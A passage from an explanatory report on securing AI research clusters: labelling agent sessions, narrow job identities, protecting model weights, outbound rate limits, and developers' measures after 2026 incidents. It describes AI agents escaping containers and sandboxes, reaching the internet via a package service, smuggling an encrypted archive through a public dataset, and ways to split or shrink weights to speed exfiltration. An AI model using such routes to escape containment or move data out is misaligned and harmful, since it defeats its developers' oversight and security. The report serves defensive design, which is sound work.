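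The developer can reduce this by watching transfers between compartments instead of reads, since most sessions should never make a transfer. It can also compare each transfer with the agent's task, though this works badly for agents that troubleshoot the whole cluster. For those agents, restricting transfers to, for instance, an error code and a machine name may be easier than judging whether each one is suspicious.

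### When every session ends up restricted

A session gains labels as it reads and never loses them, which can make the labels useless. Suppose an agent opens 50 items during a task and each has a 5 percent chance of carrying another compartment's label. The session has a 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent, chance of staying within its own compartment, so about 92 percent of sessions end up restricted. Whatever those sessions write also carries the extra labels, so later sessions are more likely to pick them up. Eventually most files have most labels, and few people are allowed to read the results.

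*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion. One remedy is to label smaller pieces of data, so that an agent that needs one line of a log doesn't pick up the labels of the rest. FIDES's variables also help, because a session takes on a variable's label only if it opens the variable. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that tracking variables can slow agents considerably. The simplest remedy is to start a new session for each task, with an empty label and no memory of the previous session.

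Researchers are also trying to measure how much each input affects a model's answer. They might remove one document and run the model again. If the answer stays the same, the system could perhaps remove the document's label. Rerunning long tasks takes a lot of compute, and a single unchanged answer doesn't prove that the document had no influence.

People will have to decide when to remove some labels. For example, a person might approve a summary of ALPINE's results for SUMMIT, or allow an agent to follow the documentation of a well-known library. A digital signature can prove that the documentation came from the library's maintainers, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cautions that it doesn't prove the content is safe, because an intruder may have taken over a maintainer's account.

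Intruders will try to obtain these exceptions. Microsoft's example policy for chat messages lets an agent share data with new readers automatically only if nothing untrusted has influenced the session. Otherwise, the agent asks the user and names the people who would gain access. The user can check those names, but she will do so carefully only if such requests are rare. In the example above, 92 percent of sessions end up restricted, so she would get requests throughout the day.

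## Limiting cluster jobs, access to weights and outbound traffic

Labels record what an agent session has read, but cluster jobs do much of the reading in AI research, and they may have access to data and weights that the agent can't open.

### Why permission to submit a job can be permission to read

Suppose a pretraining team's agent is allowed to edit scripts, queue jobs and read their logs, but not to open the training data or the team's checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights from different points in training. The cluster runs all the team's jobs under one service account that can open both. An intruder who controls the agent can submit a job that copies part of a data file into its log, and then read the log. The job is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because it uses the service account's access on behalf of an agent that lacks it.

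Hiding the logs from the agent would not solve this, because a job can also put data in its metrics, plots and output files, and the agent needs some of these to do research. A designer should assume that anyone who chooses a job's code and reads its output can read whatever the job can.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how much an intruder's reach depends on the identity a job runs under. OpenAI reports that one of its agents obtained a temporary credential belonging to a worker machine. The agent could read details of that machine and the container on it, but the cluster refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. Another agent, which had started from the same kind of machine, used a worker's service account that had permission to read the secret for the connector to Hugging Face's other clusters.

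### Three ways to run a job

| Design | What the job may open | What an intruder in the agent's session can get from it | Work it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The job runs with the agent's rights | Whatever the agent may open | Nothing he couldn't already open | Small tests on data the agent needs to see |
| The job has its own narrow identity | One dataset and one checkpoint | That dataset and checkpoint, if he controls the code and can read the output | Training with new code |
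| The agent names a checkpoint, and a separate service loads it | No weights, as far as the agent's own code is concerned | Scores or samples of the model's text | Standard evaluations |

The first design stops an agent from gaining permissions by submitting a job. But an agent that trains models would then need its own permission to open the training data and checkpoints, so an intruder who controlled the agent could read them without submitting a job.

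In the second design, the cluster issues a credential that works only for one job and expires when the job ends. It might cover one dataset, one starting checkpoint and an empty folder for the results. The developer has to derive this list from the researcher's request, as it would for the agent's own rights. An intruder can still copy the job's dataset but can't reach the rest of the store.

In the third design, the agent sends a request such as "run checkpoint 1400 on the maths test". A service checks that the researcher may use that checkpoint, loads it on machines the agent can't reach, and returns a score. The agent never receives the checkpoint itself, just as an agent with a credential broker never receives the password. Even if an intruder could make the scores encode the weights, extracting one terabyte would take at least 2.5 billion evaluations if each returned 100 numbers of four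 bytes.

This protection depends on the service running only the developer's code. If the agent can supply its own scoring function and the service runs it next to the weights, that function can read them. Researchers who study a model's inner workings or change its design need direct access to the weights, so the third design won't work for them. A developer can run those jobs under an identity with few permissions, in a cluster with no route to the internet, and have someone check the results before they leave the cluster.

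### Keeping weights in few places

The third design follows RAND's (2024) advice on protecting model weights, which came after interviews with 32 experts. RAND advised developers to keep all copies on a few closely monitored systems, and to have people and programs use the weights through narrow interfaces that resist copying.

The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so copying them is easier to notice than most thefts. Most people who use a model need only its answers, not free access to its weights. RAND contrasts the weights with the model's architecture, the structure of the network before training. The architecture is far smaller, many more employees need to know it, and an engineer can memorize it.

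A thief restricted to a narrow interface can still collect a model's answers and train another model to imitate it. A limit on how many answers each researcher's agents may request would slow this down, though heavy legitimate use would make the limit hard to set.

OpenAI had already restricted access to stored weights before the July incident. Its *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes requiring more than one person to approve access to the storage that holds them. After the incident, OpenAI moved the checkpoints of the model behind most of the attack to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations, and began replacing their encryption keys. Tracking down copies is slow and uncertain, and a developer can avoid it by preventing them from spreading in the first place.

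Developers' safety frameworks also cover weights, mostly in general terms. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a model as capable as Astra even when only employees use it. The measures in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) include encryption and tighter access controls for Astra's checkpoints. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* makes it a priority to prevent the theft, sabotage or manipulation of the company's models.

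Encrypting a checkpoint protects it from someone who steals the stored file, but an intruder who controls the code of a job with permission to decrypt the checkpoint can still read the weights.

### Quotas, clusters, virtual machines and code review

A quota limits how many processors a team's jobs may use. It stops an intruder from using the whole cluster, but not from copying a folder of research notes, because that job needs only one processor for a few seconds.

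Limiting how much data each job may read is more useful. A job that trains on a 50-gigabyte dataset does not need to read five terabytes. The limit works badly for weights, because researchers move them around all day in their ordinary work. If a team evaluates a one-terabyte checkpoint 20 times a day, an intruder who copies it once adds only 5 percent to the normal traffic. The size of the weights helps the defender mainly at the edge of the cluster, where large transfers should be rare.

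Separate clusters protect a compartment even if an intruder becomes the administrator of another compartment's cluster. Each cluster needs its own administrator accounts, since a connector with rights on several clusters would let an intruder reach them all. Separate clusters also leave processors idle. If two teams each need up to 800 processors, but never more than 1,000 in total at once, they can share a cluster of 1,000, while two separate clusters would need 1,600 in total.

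Within a cluster, developers often run jobs in containers, which share the host machine's kernel (the core of its operating system). A flaw in that kernel can let a job take over the host. On July 19, OpenAI's agents escaped a container by adapting a published attack on a recently discovered Linux flaw. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so the same attack would normally give an intruder control of only the virtual machine. The intruder would need a second flaw, in the software that runs virtual machines, to reach the host. On July 20, OpenAI required every job in its container service to use a small virtual machine.

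The developer can also review a job's code before it runs. The cluster then has to run exactly the version the reviewer approved, with a fixed version of every package, or the agent could change something after the review. Changes to a setting such as the learning rate could skip review if the cluster accepts only a number within a set range.

Code review should catch a script that opens another team's folder. It is less reliable against a script that misuses data it needs, because a training job legitimately reads a lot of data and writes large files. A reviewer could easily miss a few extra lines that hide some of that data in the output, so a job with reviewed code still needs an identity with narrow permissions.

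### How long a theft takes

An intruder who gets past these limits still has to send the data he has collected out of the network. The time this takes is the size of the data in bits divided by the connection speed in bits per second. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so sending it at 1 megabit (a million bits) per second takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. The sizes and speeds below are only illustrative.

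| What the intruder takes | Size | One agent limited to 1 megabit per second | A thousand agents with that limit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 93 days | 2.2 hours |
| A folder of training recipes | 10 megabytes | 80 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| A one-page description of a method | 5 kilobytes | 0.04 seconds | Well under a millisecond |

An intruder who controls the orchestrator can divide the weights among a thousand agents, each of which stays within its own limit. The developer therefore has to limit the agents' combined outbound traffic. If the thousand agents share 1 megabit per second, sending out the terabyte of weights takes 93 days again.

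A low total limit is hard to combine with ordinary work. If each agent has to send 10 megabytes a day to outside services, a thousand agents need an average of 0.93 megabits per second, which barely fits under the limit. Thirty thousand agents need about 28 megabits per second, and an intruder who used all of that capacity could send out the terabyte in a little over three days. The developer can avoid this by setting a separate, much lower limit for the cluster that holds the weights, since jobs there should rarely need to send anything outside. That limit also has to cover traffic to the company's other clusters. Otherwise, the intruder can move the weights to an ordinary cluster at full speed and send them out from there.

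Even a transfer time of 93 days may not prevent a theft. The state-backed attacker at RAND's fourth level of protection has a year, enough to take almost four terabytes at 1 megabit per second. He could also shrink the weights first by storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16, which would cut the transfer to about 23 days but make the model somewhat worse. A rate limit protects weights only if the developer notices the transfer before it finishes, so someone has to investigate a small, steady flow of data that continues for weeks.

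Anthropic announced limits on outbound traffic in May 2025, in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, when it adopted stricter security rules for its newest model. It explained that the weights are so large that slow enough outbound traffic gives the defender an advantage. The company expected to lower the limits over time until an intruder would find it very difficult to get the weights out undetected, even after largely taking over the systems that held them.

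Rate limits protect algorithmic insights far less well. A limit low enough to make the 10-megabyte folder take 93 days would be about 10 bits per second, which is too slow even for a short email. During the July attack, agents encrypted a private 16-megabyte archive of test material, split it into five parts, and uploaded them to a public dataset. At 1 megabit per second, that upload would take about two minutes, and the encryption would have hidden the contents from a filter that matches known text.

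A developer has to protect insights mainly by limiting who and what can read them. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, former employees said that anyone at OpenAI with access to its code could see the technical details behind many of the company's projects. If an agent had the same access, an intruder could use it to find those details without sending much data, however low the outbound limit was. OpenAI responded that it invests heavily in security against insiders, criminals and states.

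### Anthropic's measures as of August 2026

Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in April 2026, partly because its use of agents had outgrown its older ways of controlling access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The results include several limits on clusters and weights:

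- Clusters block all outbound traffic by default.
- Fewer people and automated accounts have standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data.
- Internal services have to verify each other's identity before they communicate.
- The company has retired some old configurations and shared internal services.

Blocking traffic by default is stricter than slowing it down, because a job can't send anything until someone approves a destination. But an approved route can still carry stolen data, so it also needs a limit on volume. Anthropic did not give a rate for its approved routes in August, so we can't repeat the calculation above with its numbers.

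Anthropic had applied this thinking less consistently to its tests of models' hacking ability. In July it disclosed that models had broken into real systems from an outside company's test environment, where someone had left internet access on by mistake. Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on the environment's configuration as its only layer of defence. It also checked transcripts of recent internal evaluations and found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, though none of these led to a break-in elsewhere.

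Anthropic now asks outside testers to run hacking evaluations in sandboxes that can connect only to the model's service, with the keys for that service kept outside the sandbox. Keeping the keys outside helps against the kind of attack Darktrace demonstrated, in which stolen data left through the address Claude Code uses to reach its model. If a broker outside the sandbox holds the key and passes on only requests to run the model, an intruder in the sandbox can't use the key to write to a memory store.

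Anthropic planned to work with METR on an independent review of the incidents in the tests, but it did not announce an outside test of the listed cluster controls.

### OpenAI's plan, layer by layer

OpenAI published its plan in August 2026, after its agents had reached the internet through the package service. Before the attack, it already blocked outbound traffic by default and allowed only approved routes. To keep the list of internet destinations short, it had connected many services through private network links instead. In the new plan, OpenAI treats those links as another possible way out.

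**Approved destinations.** Research clusters may send traffic only to a tightly controlled list of destinations. Approving a whole website can be too broad if an intruder can open an account there. In the July attack, agents sent commands to Hugging Face's machines through a public dataset on Hugging Face's site, and a script on the machines checked the dataset every five seconds. A developer can approve a single repository or account instead. OpenAI's plan also includes alarms for unusual amounts of data on approved connections.

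High-risk jobs can't reach the internet, either directly or through another system. If their work requires it, they can use a service that supplies stored web pages. Other research jobs can use the service to fetch live pages, but only with case-by-case approval.

One set of network controls surrounds the sandbox, and an independent set covers the whole cluster. An incident on July 9 shows why both matter. An agent gained full control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox and tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's outbound controls stopped it. The agent then got out through the package service, which those controls allowed it to contact. OpenAI says its new controls prevent a job or a compromised service from changing its own network limits or opening new routes.

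**Hardened shared services.** OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that high-risk jobs can still contact. Otherwise, an intruder could get around both network layers through a service with wider network access, as the agent did on July 9.

The plan is inconsistent about what OpenAI had finished. It lists everything under "changes made", but describes some items as rules already in force and others as work in progress.

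| Layer | Position in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Approved destinations | In progress across research clusters |
| No indirect internet access | In force for high-risk jobs, according to OpenAI |
| Two network layers | In force for high-risk jobs, according to OpenAI |
| Hardened shared services | Partly done: OpenAI had removed some services and was still changing others |
| Virtual machines for untrusted code | Required, though OpenAI was still moving some work to them |
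| Automated attacks on its own defences | First tests under way, continuous testing planned |

OpenAI paused work that did not comply with its new requirements, so the requirements could take effect before all the work met them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, said that a significant number of Astra jobs were still on hold until they could move to the new environments. The company restarted its largest reinforcement learning run under the new requirements ten days later, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) notes that some smaller experimental runs were still waiting.

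### What happened after the plan

On September 20, one of OpenAI's advanced models used a misconfigured setting to reach the internet, so the August controls had left at least one gap. OpenAI suspended training for the rest of the month while it developed and tested new methods.

In October, OpenAI announced that it would train its most advanced models without access to the live internet. The models use a large, searchable collection of stored web pages and simulated websites instead. This would also help against an outside intruder, because a model that followed instructions planted in a stored page would have no live connection to send him anything.

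The change applies to training and evaluation, so it leaves open what to do about the research agents that employees use every day. Those agents may need resources that stored copies can't replace, such as an outside code host.

Steven Adler, a former researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams inside them. He doubted that the security benefits would justify the burden for a company that did this alone. OpenAI avoids part of that burden by giving its models stored web pages instead of an internet connection, so researchers can presumably still work from elsewhere. But their connections to the cluster could then still let an intruder in or data out.

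OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new defences. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways for supposedly isolated tasks to communicate. OpenAI had designed the virtual machines to withstand this kind of attack, so these findings are a good reason to keep several independent layers. They also suggest that an intruder with a similarly capable model might find flaws that OpenAI's tests missed. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* still presented sandboxes as the main way to contain models during research.

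The outside reviews of the July attack did not test whether the new network layers work, and OpenAI ran the October tests itself. An outside team could test the layers by taking control of one high-risk sandbox, then of one shared service, and trying to send a harmless file out from each.
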